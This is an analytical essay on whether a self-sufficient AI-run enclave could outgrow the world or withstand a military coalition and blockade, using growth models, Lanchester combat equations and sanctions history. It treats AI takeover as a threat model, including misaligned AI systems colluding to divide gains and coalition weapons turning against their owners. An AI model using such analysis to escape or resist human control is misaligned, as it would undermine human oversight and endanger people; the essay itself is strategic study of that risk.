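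In a shorter article, *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Binder writes that a two-year head start in an economy that doubles every year means four times the production. By the same arithmetic, an enclave that began 400 times smaller than the rest of the world would need a head start of almost nine years to catch up, assuming the world didn't grow during that time and then grew at the same rate as the enclave.

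With no population to support, the enclave could reinvest more of its output than other economies. Binder's fastest growth figures assume that an economy reinvests everything, which no democracy is likely to do. But missiles and bunkers don't produce new factories, so protecting itself while it caught up would slow the enclave's growth. Binder calculates that an economy that reinvested half its output would double every 20 months. If the enclave did this and spent the other half on defence, it would take about 15 years to catch up with an outside world that kept growing at its present pace, and about 86 years if the outside world doubled every two years.

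### Machines with and without people

The outside world also has several billion people. Since proposing her test of self-sufficiency, Cotra has divided automation into three stages in Planned Obsolescence. At adequacy, machines can just barely keep a sector going by themselves. At parity, losing the machines would hurt output more than losing the people. At supremacy, removing the people would raise output. Chess has reached supremacy, since a human partner adds nothing to a strong computer's play and only hinders it.

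Cotra argues that people and machines are complements. If farmers had to give up their tractors, yields would probably fall by well over 90%, and the tractors produce nothing without farmers. The first AI industry that could run without people would still run far better with them. An enclave founded at that stage would compete with countries that had people as well as the same machines. Its handicap would shrink as the machines improved, but would disappear only at supremacy.

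Suppose machines working with people can double their stock every year, and machines working alone produce half as much from the same equipment. The enclave would then need at least two years for each doubling, so it would fall further behind every year despite being fully self-sufficient.

Human workers could also greatly increase the outside world's output before robots are common. *The Industrial Explosion* describes a first stage in which AI systems direct human workers. Davidson and Hadshar think this could raise physical output about tenfold within a few years, through more productive workers, better-run organisations and a larger manual workforce. An enclave without workers would get none of this increase. If the coalition achieved the full tenfold increase, the enclave would be another 3.3 doublings behind, or more than three years' growth at one doubling a year.

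The same difference affects tasks that machines can't yet do. Binder argues that these would hardly slow an ordinary economy. If people still had to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could do it, and production could grow 20-fold before anyone ran short of labour. An enclave would have nobody to do the twentieth task, so it would have to hire people outside its borders, find a way to avoid the task, or stop.

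Cotra expects that once AI research has passed all three stages, AI production will follow, and that this will mainly require deploying AI and building enough robots. But she thinks that by the time production reaches supremacy, every country will depend on an automated military, and AI systems could easily take over the world if they wanted to. So by about the time the enclave lost its handicap, its own factories would matter less than the loyalty of the AI systems running other countries' factories.

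### Who copies from whom

The objection to outgrowing the world that Davidson takes most seriously is technological diffusion, the spread of methods through trade, copying, spying and leaks. Japan and China grew faster than the United States for decades partly because followers can copy what a leader has to discover. In AI, the Chinese developer DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training techniques. Davidson thinks a country could prevent this only with a large, coordinated effort, because its own companies would want to sell products such as robots abroad, and buyers could take them apart to learn how they work.

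For an enclave, copying would work in both directions. At the start, the enclave would be the follower in most industries. It could read the world's textbooks and patents, and buy one of each machine in order to study it. Later, if its methods became better, the outside world would want to copy them. An enclave under one management could refuse to sell anything revealing, and Davidson expects diffusion to be less of a problem for a single company than for a country. Refusing has a price, however. Kokotajlo's *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* points out that a project which hoards its innovations loses the money it could have made by selling them, and may then fall behind competitors that did sell. (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate the world.)

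Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, replied to Davidson on LessWrong that the leader's technology would spread too slowly to matter. If AI sped up the leader's progress 100-fold, human engineers elsewhere would still need months or years to dissect its products, which would be obsolete by then. Spying would also become harder once no humans knew the secrets. Kokotajlo concluded that even a small nation could easily outgrow the rest of the world if it had a sizeable head start in the intelligence explosion and the rest of the world did not attack it or impose a very strong embargo or blockade. He thought a head start of years would definitely be enough and one of months might be. He added that a blockade might fail, depending on how many factories and raw materials an advanced robot economy needs to get started.

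Davidson answered that followers would have AI too. An AI system that copies a product starts with more clues than the one that invented it, so it's odd to expect AI to speed up invention but not imitation. Kokotajlo agreed that copying would be almost as fast if both sides had similar AI. They disagreed about how long one side's AI would stay far ahead. Davidson thought the software explosion might fizzle out, so that followers got nearly equal AI while industrial growth still had years to run. Kokotajlo expected the software explosion and industrial growth to overlap. If everything then moved 100 times faster than normal, a six-month lead would be worth about 50 years of military technology.

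In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), Kokotajlo argued, mostly by analogy with past wars and conquests, that an early lead could bring lasting dominance. He later decided that the argument contained a big mistake. In the exchange with Davidson, he began to describe how Israel might outgrow the world with a six-month lead and 5% of the world's computing power. He withdrew the example because the United States had over ten times more computing power and would catch up too fast, and instead assumed that the lead would last six months. An enclave would have the same difficulty, since rivals with far more computers could shorten any lead it had in software.

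### What an embargo does to the doubling time

Kokotajlo's small nation grows by selling software, drugs and films and using the money to buy raw materials and labour for its robot industry. An embargo would stop this trade. The damage would depend on whether the embargo reduced the enclave's capital, slowed its growth or cut off an essential part.

Lost capital is the least serious problem. Davidson considers what would happen if the United States suddenly stopped trading, and supposes that every country's output falls to a third, which leaves the ratio between them unchanged. In an embargo on an enclave, the outside world would lose little output. But a one-off fall to a third would set the enclave back by only 1.6 doublings, or about a year and seven months if its output still doubles every year.

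Imported machinery also matters less as the enclave grows. In a simple model from *The AI Industrial Explosion*, an existing economy sends a fixed amount of capital each year to an automated sector, which reinvests everything it makes. If the sector doubles every year, stopping the shipments after one year eventually leaves it half as large as it would otherwise have been, which is a delay of one year. Stopping them after three years delays it by about ten weeks. An embargo on these shipments therefore has to come early to cause a long delay. Both results assume that the sector can already make everything it needs.

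The coalition can keep the enclave from catching up by slowing its growth to the coalition's own pace, without stopping it. Even a smaller slowdown would delay the enclave by years. If an embargo stretched its doubling time from 12 months to 18, it would take nearly 14 years instead of nine to catch up with an outside world that kept to its present pace. If the outside world doubled every two years, the wait would rise from 17 years to 52, and if the enclave's doubling time also reached two years, it would never catch up.

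Several of Binder's calculations suggest how that might happen. The enclave would probably have to use worse robots and chips than it could have bought. Binder says in his article that even a tenfold rise in their cost wouldn't change growth significantly. But in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, making robot bodies and computing requirements ten times as expensive raises the doubling time from 1.2 years to 2.1 at present factory hours. If the outside world doubled every two years, the enclave would slowly catch up at the first rate but fall behind at the second. An enclave without its own oil or gas would also grow more slowly. Binder finds that running factories day and night on solar power and batteries gives a doubling time of about a year and a half, compared with ten and a half months on fossil fuels.

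Binder's model has no foreign trade, like an embargoed enclave, but it represents the whole United States with its borders closed. It contains every industry in the tables and assumes that each can expand or shrink in proportion to the others. An economy one-thousandth the size would therefore have one-thousandth of every chip factory and steel mill, but real plants don't scale down like that. A small enclave would have to build some of them far larger than it needed, or use cruder methods that work on a small scale. If it lacked a single essential industry and had no substitute, its growth would stop when the stockpile ran out, however fast its other industries could double.

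## Combat models: how large an enclave must be to hold off a coalition

An enclave could survive an attack with less industry than the rest of the world, because its attackers would commit only part of theirs. The minimum size it needs depends on how good its weapons are and how far greater numbers make up for lower quality. Combat models give a rough way to calculate that size.

### Lanchester's square law

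Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer, published the best-known model of this kind during the First World War. It describes a battle in which both sides aim at individual targets. Suppose R red units fight G green ones. In one unit of time, each red unit destroys r green units, and each green unit destroys g red ones. MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, writes the losses as

dR/dt = −gG

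dG/dt = −rR

Each side loses units faster when more enemies are shooting at it. Dividing the first equation by the second removes time, and collecting the R terms on one side gives

rR dR = gG dG

Integrating both sides gives

rR² − gG² = constant

If this quantity is positive at the start, it stays positive throughout the battle, so Green reaches zero first and Red wins. MacKay calls rR² and gG² the two sides' fighting strengths. A side's strength is the effectiveness of each unit times the square of the number of units.

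A force's strength grows with the square of its size because a larger force fires more shots and also spreads the enemy's fire over more targets. If 100 units fight 50 equally good ones, their strengths are 10,000 and 2,500. The larger force wins with √(10,000 − 2,500), or about 87, units left, so it loses about 13 while destroying 50. The smaller force would need units four times as effective to fight on equal terms.

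### RAND on quantity and quality

*How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, a RAND study (Burdette et al., 2026), considers whether AI will favour large numbers of cheap weapons over a few excellent ones. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* describes how the study applies the square law. In 1945, Germany's Me 262 jet fighter was roughly nine times as lethal as the American propeller-driven P-51D Mustang. Three times as many Mustangs would have cancelled that advantage, because three squared is nine.

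The same arithmetic applies to 300 advanced autonomous jets fighting 950 cheaper drones. If each jet is nine times as effective as a drone, the jets have a strength of 810,000 and the drones 902,500, so the drones win with about 300 left. The jets would destroy nine drones for each jet lost only if the two sides were equal in number. At 300 against 950, they begin by destroying fewer than three, and that ratio falls as the battle continues.

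According to ScienceBlog, the RAND researchers think nine to one is probably about as large an advantage as anyone can get against a sophisticated opponent. They also expect AI to make large forces cheaper. Autonomous aircraft need no life support, ejection seats or trained pilots, and an air force could store them for years like missiles. They estimate that China's crewed J-20 costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter similar to the experimental XQ-58 Valkyrie. Under the square law, buying 4.7 times as many aircraft would make up for a 22-to-one disadvantage in quality.

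The study's key findings, reprinted by Homeland Security News Wire, include a continuing role for the best weapons and a warning that the United States should not count on an unassailable lead in AI. But if quantity becomes more important relative to quality, the side with more industry would benefit most, and for a long time that would be the coalition.

### The threshold for an enclave

Let *s* be the enclave's share of world industry, and suppose its weapons are *q* times as effective as the coalition's and cost the same. The rest of the world has a share of 1 − *s*, and the coalition commits a fraction *f* of that. If each side's numbers are proportional to the industry it commits, the enclave holds when

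q × s² > (f × (1 − s))²

Taking square roots and rearranging gives

f < √q × s / (1 − s)

If *q* = 9, RAND's probable ceiling, an enclave with 1% of world industry could hold off a coalition that committed up to about 3% of the industry outside the enclave. An enclave with 10% could hold off a coalition that committed up to about 33%.

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute put world military spending in 2024 at 2.5% of world output. The 1% enclave could therefore narrowly survive if the outside world spent its whole peacetime military budget on fighting it, but it could not survive a serious mobilisation. Mark Harrison's *The Economics of World War II* (1998) puts military spending in 1943 at over 40% of national income in the United States, over half in Britain and about 70% in Germany. Even an enclave with 10% of world industry would lose to an outside world that mobilised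 as the United States did.

The next table turns the formula round and gives the smallest share of world industry with which an enclave could hold.

| Outside world commits | Equal weapons (*q* = 1) | *q* = 9 | *q* = 81 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% (military spending in 2024) | 2.4% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| 10% | 9.1% | 3.2% | 1.1% |
| 40% (roughly the United States in 1943) | 28.6% | 11.8% | 4.3% |
| 70% (roughly Germany in 1943) | 41.2% | 18.9% | 7.2% |

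An enclave would reach these sizes well before it matched the outside world. Suppose it starts 400 times smaller and doubles every year, while the outside world keeps growing at its current rate. With *q* = 9, it could hold off today's level of military spending after less than two years, and a 40% mobilisation after about six. It would take almost nine years to match the outside world in size.

The calculation favors the enclave because it assumes that the enclave commits all its industry. No economy can do that, since some industry has to keep the power stations running and replace worn-out machines. If the enclave commits half its industry, every threshold for *f* halves. An enclave with 1% of world industry could then hold off only 1.5% of the rest of the world's industry, which is a smaller share than the world already spends on its armed forces.

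The value of *f* also depends on how many countries join. If states with half of the outside world's industry each commit 40% of it, *f* is 20%. The formula can't predict *f*, which depends on politics.

### Stocks of weapons and new production

A further difficulty is that Lanchester's equations describe one battle between forces that receive no reinforcements, while an enclave's main asset might be its factories. The equations can include them. If Red builds *u* new units per unit of time and Green builds *v*, then

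dR/dt = u − gG

dG/dt = v − rR

and Red wins if

√r × (R + u/√(rg)) > √g × (G + v/√(rg))

Each side in effect adds to its starting force whatever it can build in a time of 1/√(rg). If each weapon on either side destroys an average of one enemy a year, that time is a year. If each destroys one a day, it is only a day, and the starting stocks determine the outcome.

In a slow war, the square law applies to production rates, so comparing shares of industry is reasonable. A fast war would favour the coalition over a young enclave, because states have accumulated weapons for decades and the enclave would have only a few years' output. More lethal weapons make wars faster in this model, so an enclave could not safely rely on building an army after the attack began.

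### How well the law fits real battles

The square law has a poor empirical record. *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025) notes that chance plays a large part in combat and that simulations with Lanchester's model have matched particular historical battles poorly. In the Royal Air Force's journal *Air Power Review*, Horwood, MacKay and Price tested the law on data from several air campaigns, where it ought to work best because pilots aim at individual aircraft. They found that the law doesn't fit air combat and that results consistently differed between attack and defence. They think air power theory has obscured this difference by emphasising attack in concentrated force.

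The Dupuy Institute, which studies historical combat, describes a wider "base of sand" problem in military modelling, meaning that there is so little evidence about how combat works that detailed models may rest on guesses. It says modellers have long known this and done little about it. Three modellers published a partly critical rebuttal in 2018. The dispute matters less for the threshold formula than for a detailed war simulation, because the formula shouldn't be expected to be accurate to a percentage point. But the formula could still be wrong by several times, since even its exponent is in doubt.

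Lanchester also proposed a linear law, in which strength is effectiveness times number, not number squared. *Modeling Competitive Dynamics with Heterogeneous Lanchester Equations* (2019), which applies such models to the Battle of Kursk, describes the linear law as the result of a series of one-on-one duels. Soldiers waiting their turn don't help those already fighting. According to *A Generalization of Lanchester's Model of Warfare* (2021), a small increase in numbers can't make up for poor fighting ability as easily under the linear law as it can under the square law.

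This would help an enclave with good weapons. Its threshold becomes

f < q × s / (1 − s)

so with *q* = 9, an enclave with 1% of world industry could hold off about 9% of the rest instead of 3%. With 10%, it could hold off everybody. The last column of the table above, which uses *q* = 81 under the square law, also gives the results for *q* = 9 under the linear law.

MacKay advises a side whose strength is in numbers to bring all its units into action as quickly as possible. An enclave would want to prevent that, for instance by making attackers come through a mountain pass or a narrow strait. It could do this more easily against ground robots than against missiles arriving from every direction.

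### Defending, dispersing and distance

Soldiers have a rule of thumb that an attacker needs three times the defender's strength. If strength means numbers, the defender has a ninefold advantage in effectiveness under the square law. An enclave with this advantage and weapons nine times as good would have *q* = 81, and with 1% of world industry it could hold off a coalition with about 9% of the rest. However, the rule comes from assaults on prepared positions, so it is of little use for judging missile strikes on targets behind them, such as electrical transformers.

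Defenders do better still if attackers can't see them. In the ambush model, which the Kursk paper credits to Deitchman, the attacker fires into an area while the hidden defender aims at individual attackers. Let R now be the hidden defenders, and let *g* be the share of them that one attacker destroys per unit of time. Red's losses then depend on both sides' numbers:

dR/dt = −gGR

dG/dt = −rR

The same steps as before show that the defenders win if 2rR > gG². Numbers still matter more to the attacker than to the defender, but *g* falls when the defenders spread out. If they spread over twice the area, each shell hits half as many, and the attackers need about 41% more units. Drones and missile launchers could benefit from spreading out, but a chip factory is harder to disperse, and RAND's work on hiding and finding doesn't settle which has the advantage.

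Dispersal can weaken an enclave if the coalition can attack one site at a time. Suppose an enclave divides its forces equally among ten sites that can't help one another. Under the square law, each site has a hundredth of the original strength, so the ten together have a tenth. The threshold falls by a factor of √10, from about 3% to 1% for an enclave with 1% of world industry. Dispersal still protects against a single lucky strike, and under the linear law it doesn't reduce total strength. But an enclave scattered over several continents would be much weaker than one with the same industry in one place, unless its forces could quickly reinforce each site.

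A state's power declines as it fights farther from home, because it has to move and supply its forces. The economist Kenneth Boulding called this the loss-of-strength gradient in *Conflict and Defense* (1962). If the coalition can keep only half as many units in action near the enclave, the enclave's threshold doubles. A few missiles can have the same effect as added distance. NDTV's *America's Battlefield Dominance Is Under Serious Threat*, an opinion article about the 2026 war with Iran, says the US Navy was very cautious about bringing its $13 billion aircraft carriers within range of Iranian fire near the Strait of Hormuz. But a coalition of most of the world's states would probably include some of the enclave's neighbours and could use their bases.

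The NDTV article also gives an example of defence costing far more than attack. A Patriot interceptor costs an estimated $4 million, and the Iranian Shahed drone it shoots down costs $7,000 to $35,000, so the attacker spends less than one cent for each dollar the defender spends. This comparison omits the damage the drone would have done, and an expensive missile can be worth firing to save a more expensive power station. But the United States used about half its Patriot stock in the war. An enclave that relied on such weapons could run out of them long before its attackers ran out of drones, so it would need interceptors that cost little more than the drones they shoot down.

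### How far ahead an enclave's weapons could be

RAND's ceiling of nine to one comes from fights between advanced industrial states. The ratio can be far higher against a weaker opponent. At Omdurman in 1898, about 26,000 British, Egyptian and Sudanese troops with machine guns and artillery fought some 50,000 Mahdists. The British-led force killed around 12,000 Mahdists and lost about 48 men. If the square law held, it was roughly 500 times as effective per soldier. An enclave with 1% of world industry and the same superiority could hold off a coalition that committed 22% of the rest of the world's industry.

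That would still not be enough against full mobilisation. To hold off 40%, the 1% enclave would need *q* to be about 1,600, and to hold off 100% it would need almost 10,000. Such values seem absurd for weapons of the same generation, but less so if, as Kokotajlo suggests, a six-month lead during a very fast intelligence explosion could be worth 50 years of military technology. Nobody knows what *q* would be between armies 50 years apart, and it would vary from weapon to weapon. Stealthy aircraft might be nearly invulnerable in the air but easy to destroy on their runways.

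History Guild's *Frederick Lanchester and why quantity has a quality all of its own* discusses an earlier RAND analysis in which a Chinese force overcame a 27-to-one American advantage in aircraft quality, a larger advantage than the one RAND now treats as a probable ceiling. Under the square law, a little more than five times as many aircraft would be enough to offset that advantage. The article concludes that numbers, persistence and technical quality would decide a future air campaign, probably in that order.

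Quality may not behave like a single number. *Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems* (2026) simulates one swarm of drones attacking another. Below a certain weapons range, the defenders became nearly useless, and the attacking swarm's effective size rose by a factor of 10 to 100. This change was not obvious in advance, because every formula in the simulation changed smoothly with range. The result applies only to the flight rules and weapons in that simulation. But if an enclave had a similar weakness, a tenfold rise in the coalition's effective numbers would reduce a 3% threshold to 0.3%. An enclave that had never fought a war might not discover the weakness until the coalition did.

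### What happens when both sides spend more

The offence-defence balance is how much an attacker must spend to overcome each dollar spent on defence. Under the square law with equal prices, the attacker must spend √*q* dollars for every dollar the enclave spends. This ratio is the same whether the two sides spend millions or trillions.

In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe studied models of ground invasions and cyberattacks and found that increases in spending on both sides tended to favour the attacker at first and the defender later. A small army leaves gaps in a long border, so a growing attacker can find a way through. Once the defender has enough troops to cover the whole border, further growth on both sides makes it harder to break in.

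Software gives a simple example. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and the attacker and defender each have the same chance *p* of finding any one of them. The defender fixes every flaw it finds. The attacker can use only those that it alone has found, which on average number

100 × p × (1 − p)

If the attacker and defender each independently find 10% of 100 flaws, the attacker has on average nine that the defender missed. At 50% it has 25, and at 99% about one. Better bug-finding on both sides therefore helps the attacker until each finds half the flaws, and helps the defender after that.

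An enclave might reach the later stage early. It could have a short border and write all its own software, which would leave it less to defend than a large country. It could also refuse to install anything it had not checked. A coalition would then be unable to shut it down remotely and would need people or machines on site.

But when the attacker needs only one hit, more spending on both sides can keep favouring the attacker. Suppose an enclave depends on one lithography plant and can intercept 99% of incoming missiles. If the coalition fires 100, the chance that at least one gets through is 63%. If both sides double their missiles and interceptors, so that each missile still has a 1% chance of getting through, that chance rises to 87%. Spare plants would change this, though a small enclave might struggle to afford one.

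The balance between attack and defence may also shift back and forth as weapons change. In *The Art of Swarming*, a CSIS report, Jensen (2026) argues that cheap sensors and long-range fire have made gathering forces for an attack deadly, but that drone swarms could make attacks viable again if commanders have a clear plan for using them. An enclave designed to survive today's weapons might face different ones by the time it was finished.

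### Would the outside world have the same technology?

Much of the calculation depends on *q*, which depends on how far the enclave's AI is ahead of everyone else's. If Vitalik Buterin is right in *My response to AI 2027* that everyone else's defences would improve too, the enclave's lead would usually be too small for an easy victory.

Besides defences against disease, Buterin considers cyberattacks and persuasion. An AI system that only the attacker has will find many software flaws at first, but if developers can use similar systems, they can find the flaws before release. Buterin expects some bugs to remain in less important programs and in places where people's intentions are hard to specify, but not in the code that keeps people alive. For persuasion, he proposes that everyone have their own AI system to check what a more capable one tells them. A high chance that an attack would partly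 fail might deter an AI system that already had a lot to lose, so the defences don't have to guarantee a clean victory.

Buterin was writing about people defending themselves against an AI system that controls most of the world's power, whereas in an assault on an enclave the coalition would be the attacker. If technology spreads, as he claims, *q* would be close to 1, and an enclave with 1% of world industry could hold off only about 1% of the rest. But if secure software favours defenders, as he also claims, the coalition couldn't hack the enclave's factories either. He concedes that defence is unrealistic when one side gets very far ahead, the case that worries Kokotajlo.

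One critic accepted that Buterin's defences might prevent a sudden defeat, but did not accept that they would prevent defeat altogether. In the critic's example, France might protect its power grid and networks from a superintelligent hacker and still lose to an army of robots built in the United States and China. This argument is about industrial size, and a coalition would have more factories than a small enclave, so it favours the coalition.

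Commenters in the same discussion also returned to a more serious problem for the coalition, which is whether its own AI systems would be loyal. Governments could buy military AI from several companies so that no single system commanded everything. One commenter doubted that the United States would do this, because it would slow the country down in a race with China and officials would already believe their main system was safe. Another worry was that even systems developed separately might all be misaligned and agree to divide the gains among themselves.

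Another participant asked why AI systems would deal only with each other. A group of them that sided with people could expose the rest, and people could make their promises believable through courts and contracts, which conspirators could not use. A commenter replied that he or she favoured offering such deals but thought they would not reliably prevent a takeover. Systems much smarter than people would probably find ways to communicate, and people might not offer enough to satisfy a system that wanted a lot.

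Weapons that turn against a coalition can do it more damage than a technological gap. Suppose an enclave with 5% of world industry fights a coalition that commits 40% of the rest, and their weapons are equally good, but the coalition has 7.6 times as many. The coalition could switch off 86% of its weapons because it distrusted them and still win. If the weapons turned against it instead, it would lose once about 44% had turned, because each one would also add to the enclave's force.

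## The historical record of sanctions and blockade

A coalition that didn't want to fight an enclave, or didn't trust its own weapons, could try to cut off the enclave's supplies instead. Governments have done this to one another for centuries, often with disappointing results.

### How often sanctions succeed

*Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, by Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott, first published in 1985, contains the best-known data on sanctions. The 1990 edition covers 115 cases since 1914 and reports a success rate of 34%. It scores each case from 1 to 4 on how far the government imposing the sanctions got what it wanted, and from 1 to 4 on how much the sanctions contributed, and counts the case as a success if the product of the two scores is at least 9. A somewhat successful outcome (3) to which sanctions made a modest contribution (3) therefore qualifies, but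 a complete success (4) to which they made a minor contribution (2) does not.

In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, Pape (1997) re-examined the 40 cases that Hufbauer, Schott and Elliott had counted as successes and accepted only five. He attributed 18 to force, such as an invasion, a coup or a guerrilla war. In eight he found no evidence that the target had made the concessions demanded. Six were trade disputes, which he did not count as economic sanctions, and three were unclear. One supposed success was the League of Nations' pressure on Greece in 1925, although the League had rejected economic sanctions in favour of a show of naval force.

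Pape's count of five successes in 115 cases is a rate of about 4%. But he credits sanctions only if nothing else explains the target's change of behaviour more credibly, so when a government uses sanctions and force together, he usually attributes the change to force. His count therefore measures whether sanctions work by themselves. Elliott and Pape continued the argument in the journal *International Security*, where Pape made his case in *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work*.

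Researchers now have far more cases. The third edition of *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* uses 174 case studies, and *The Global Sanctions Data Base* (2025) lists 1,547 sanctions between 1950 and 2023. *Five Key Conditions Associated with Successful Sanctions Outcomes* (2019), from the American think tank CNAS, puts the academic consensus on the success rate at about 40% for conventional trade and financial sanctions and about 20% for most targeted ones. More cases make the average more precise, but it still depends on how researchers define success.

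The choice of cases also distorts the measured success rate. *Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005* points out that early scholars mostly studied prominent sanctions, which were prominent because they had lasted a long time. A target that gives in within a week attracts less attention, and one that gives in to a threat never faces sanctions. Suppose a government threatens 100 others with sanctions. Sixty give in at once, and ten of the remaining 40 give in after sanctions begin. The sanctions then have a success rate of only 25%, although the government got its way 70% of the time.

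Enclaves would probably follow a similar pattern. An enclave that expected to fail under a blockade would have good reason not to provoke one, so the enclaves that were blockaded would tend to be the best prepared, unless the coalition acted early.

### Changing a policy and stopping an industry

Most of these statistics measure whether a government changed its policy. A coalition might want a policy change from an enclave too, such as the AI systems agreeing to accept inspectors. But it might also want the factories to stop, whether or not the AI systems agreed.

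Pape distinguishes economic sanctions from economic warfare. Sanctions are meant to hurt a country until its government or people give way, so he measures their pressure by the loss of national output. Economic warfare is meant to weaken a country's armed forces by weakening its economy, so he measures it by the change in military production. The British blockade of Germany in the First World War was both. Pape thinks it failed as a sanction, because hungry Germans did not force their government to surrender, but succeeded as economic warfare, because it contributed to Germany's military defeat.

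We can learn little from the data about stopping an industry. Hufbauer, Schott and Elliott counted ten attempts to impair an enemy's military potential and judged two successful. These were the Allied campaigns in the two world wars, when millions of soldiers were also fighting. In 34 of the 40 cases they judged successful overall, the estimated loss was under 5% of the target's output. The largest loss, 14.3% for Iran in the early 1950s, would not stop a large economy.

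*Do Economic Warfare and Sanctions Work?* (Broadberry and Harrison, 2025) draws on eight case studies of conflicts since 1688. It finds no long war that either side could have won by economic warfare alone. Economic warfare worked when the target also had to fight, because fighting used up resources that the blockade made harder to replace.

### Four blockades

**Germany, 1914–1918.** When the First World War began, Germany produced about 80% of its food and Britain produced 35%. Each tried to starve the other. *Blockading Britain and Germany during World War 1* (Broadberry and Vonyó, 2025) explains why Germany went hungry despite being more self-sufficient.

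The British blockade took years to become tight. At first the navy stopped only goods with a military use, and German buyers got much of the rest through the Netherlands and Scandinavia. Some of it apparently came from Britain, since the share of British exports going to the northern neutral countries doubled in the first six months of the war. Britain extended the blockade to all goods in March 1915 and pressed the neutrals to import only what they needed themselves. But it had to avoid offending the United States, the most powerful neutral, until the Americans joined the war in April 1917, 32 months after it began. An enclave that kept doubling every year would grow more than sixfold in that time.

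In 1917 German imports were 61% below their 1913 level and exports 80% below. German industry found many substitutes. Chemists used the new Haber-Bosch process to make nitrates for fertiliser and explosives from nitrogen in the air. The state subsidised mining for metals such as nickel and tungsten, and collected household objects to recycle their copper and brass. Oil was harder to replace, and benzene made from coke could substitute for only some of it.

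The worst shortage was of food. *Economic Warfare* (Harrison, 2023) estimates that Germany's supply fell from 90 trillion calories in 1913 to 51 trillion in 1917. Lost imports accounted for only 11 trillion of that fall. The rest came from smaller German harvests, because the army had taken men and horses from the farms and the munitions factories had taken the nitrates. Officials made matters worse by ordering a slaughter of pigs to save grain. Farmers killed nine million by April 1915, and it became clear only later how much the fields had depended on the manure.

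Broadberry and Harrison think Germany could have survived the blockade fairly easily if it had not also been fighting a war. An enclave that had to fight during a blockade would have a similar problem.

**Biafra, 1967–1970.** Biafra, in south-east Nigeria, declared independence in 1967, and the Nigerian government blockaded it. Church charities flew in food at night and France secretly supplied weapons, but two million Biafrans starved, according to Pape. The blockade also made it harder for Biafra to import weapons or pay for them. Biafra still fought for two and a half years and collapsed only when 200,000 Nigerian troops overran its last strongholds.

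Hufbauer, Schott and Elliott estimate Biafra's economic loss from the blockade at only 5.2% of output. If that is even roughly right, total output is a poor measure of a blockade's harm, because a small loss of output can include the food people need to survive.

**Rhodesia, 1965–1979.** The white minority government of Rhodesia, a British colony that is now Zimbabwe, declared independence in 1965 to avoid majority rule. In 1968 the United Nations imposed comprehensive sanctions binding on all its members. South Africa refused to support them, as did Portugal, which ruled neighbouring Mozambique. According to Mlambo's *Honoured More in the Breach than in the Observance*, most of the countries that promised to enforce the sanctions either broke them or did little. Hufbauer's essay for Cato Unbound lists Rhodesia among the cases in which informed officials had not expected much from sanctions.

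Rhodesia redirected its trade, used its own hydroelectric power and made African workers bear much of the cost. Big business also helped the government survive, as Gwande (2025) discusses in *'Propping up the rebellion'*. Hufbauer, Schott and Elliott put the damage from sanctions at 13% of output, one of their highest figures, but Pape says the sanctions had little effect on the economy for ten years. He argues that the government sought terms because guerrillas gained bases in Mozambique and more Soviet and Chinese aid from the mid-1970s. Mlambo says historians still disagree about how much the sanctions mattered.

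**Russia since 2022.** After Russia invaded Ukraine, Western governments froze much of its central bank's reserves, restricted its oil sales and banned exports of advanced chips to it. Rosstat, the Russian statistics agency, reported that output fell by 1 to 2% in 2022 and then grew by roughly 4% in each of the next two years. Much of that growth was military spending, so it is a poor measure of living standards, but it shows that the factories kept running. *The Global Sanctions Data Base* estimates that the sanctions reduced Russia's trade with the countries imposing them, but the average effect was relatively small. Russia also sold more oil to India and China, and middlemen in several countries resold Western chips to it.

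The table uses the output losses that Hufbauer, Schott and Elliott estimated for the first three cases.

| Target | What ran short | Who kept supplying it | Loss of output | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Food, oil, some metals | Neutral neighbours, until 1917 | 7.1% | Four years, until military defeat |
| Biafra | Food, weapons | Charities, France | 5.2% | Two and a half years, until conquest |
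| Rhodesia | Oil, foreign credit | South Africa, Portugal, firms elsewhere | 13% | 14 years, until guerrillas forced a settlement |
| Russia | Advanced chips, Western machinery | China and other countries outside the sanctions | 1–2% in 2022, by official figures | Industry still running |

Rhodesia lasted longest, and it had a friendly neighbour with ports and no strong enemy army on its border for the first ten years. Biafra had neither advantage. Four cases can't establish a rule, but they suggest that an enclave's neighbours would matter as much as its industry. Rhodesia and Biafra were also small, and a small economy normally has to import more kinds of goods than a large one. An enclave would have to do without the imports that made up for their small size, unless some outsiders were willing to break the blockade.

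### Why few goods are indispensable

The economist Mancur Olson thought that blockades and bombing achieved less than planners expected because the planners underestimated substitution. As Mark Harrison summarises the argument in a VoxEU column, military planners look for an essential good, such as food or oil, and assume that the enemy will collapse without it. Olson argued that only some uses of any such good are essential, so a country that loses part of its supply can first give up the uses that are wasteful or merely convenient.

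In 1943, for example, American bombers destroyed much of the capacity of the Schweinfurt factories, which made about half of Germany's ball bearings, but German war production hardly suffered. Manufacturers had been using ball bearings in many machines where plain bearings would do, so they could save the remaining ball bearings for the machines that needed them while workers rebuilt the lost capacity elsewhere.

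Britain did something similar with food. By 1942 its food imports had fallen to half their rate in the first nine months of the Second World War, but calories eaten per person hardly changed. In the First World War, British farmers had ploughed up pasture to grow grain and potatoes, which give more calories per acre than meat. Britain had also let its buildings and machines wear out. According to Broadberry and Vonyó, net investment fell from an average of £77 million a year before that war to minus £28 million in 1916, which saved shipping space that would have carried timber and steel.

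Substitution has limits. Olson expected it to work best when a country was rich enough to have many inessential uses to give up, and when the enemy cut off only part of the supply. Germany's oil supply in 1944 met neither condition for long. Germany was already making petrol from coal because it had so little oil, and it lost access to the Romanian oilfields in August. Repeated bombing of its synthetic fuel plants cut production below what it used. Its plan for the December offensive in the Ardennes relied on capturing Allied fuel.

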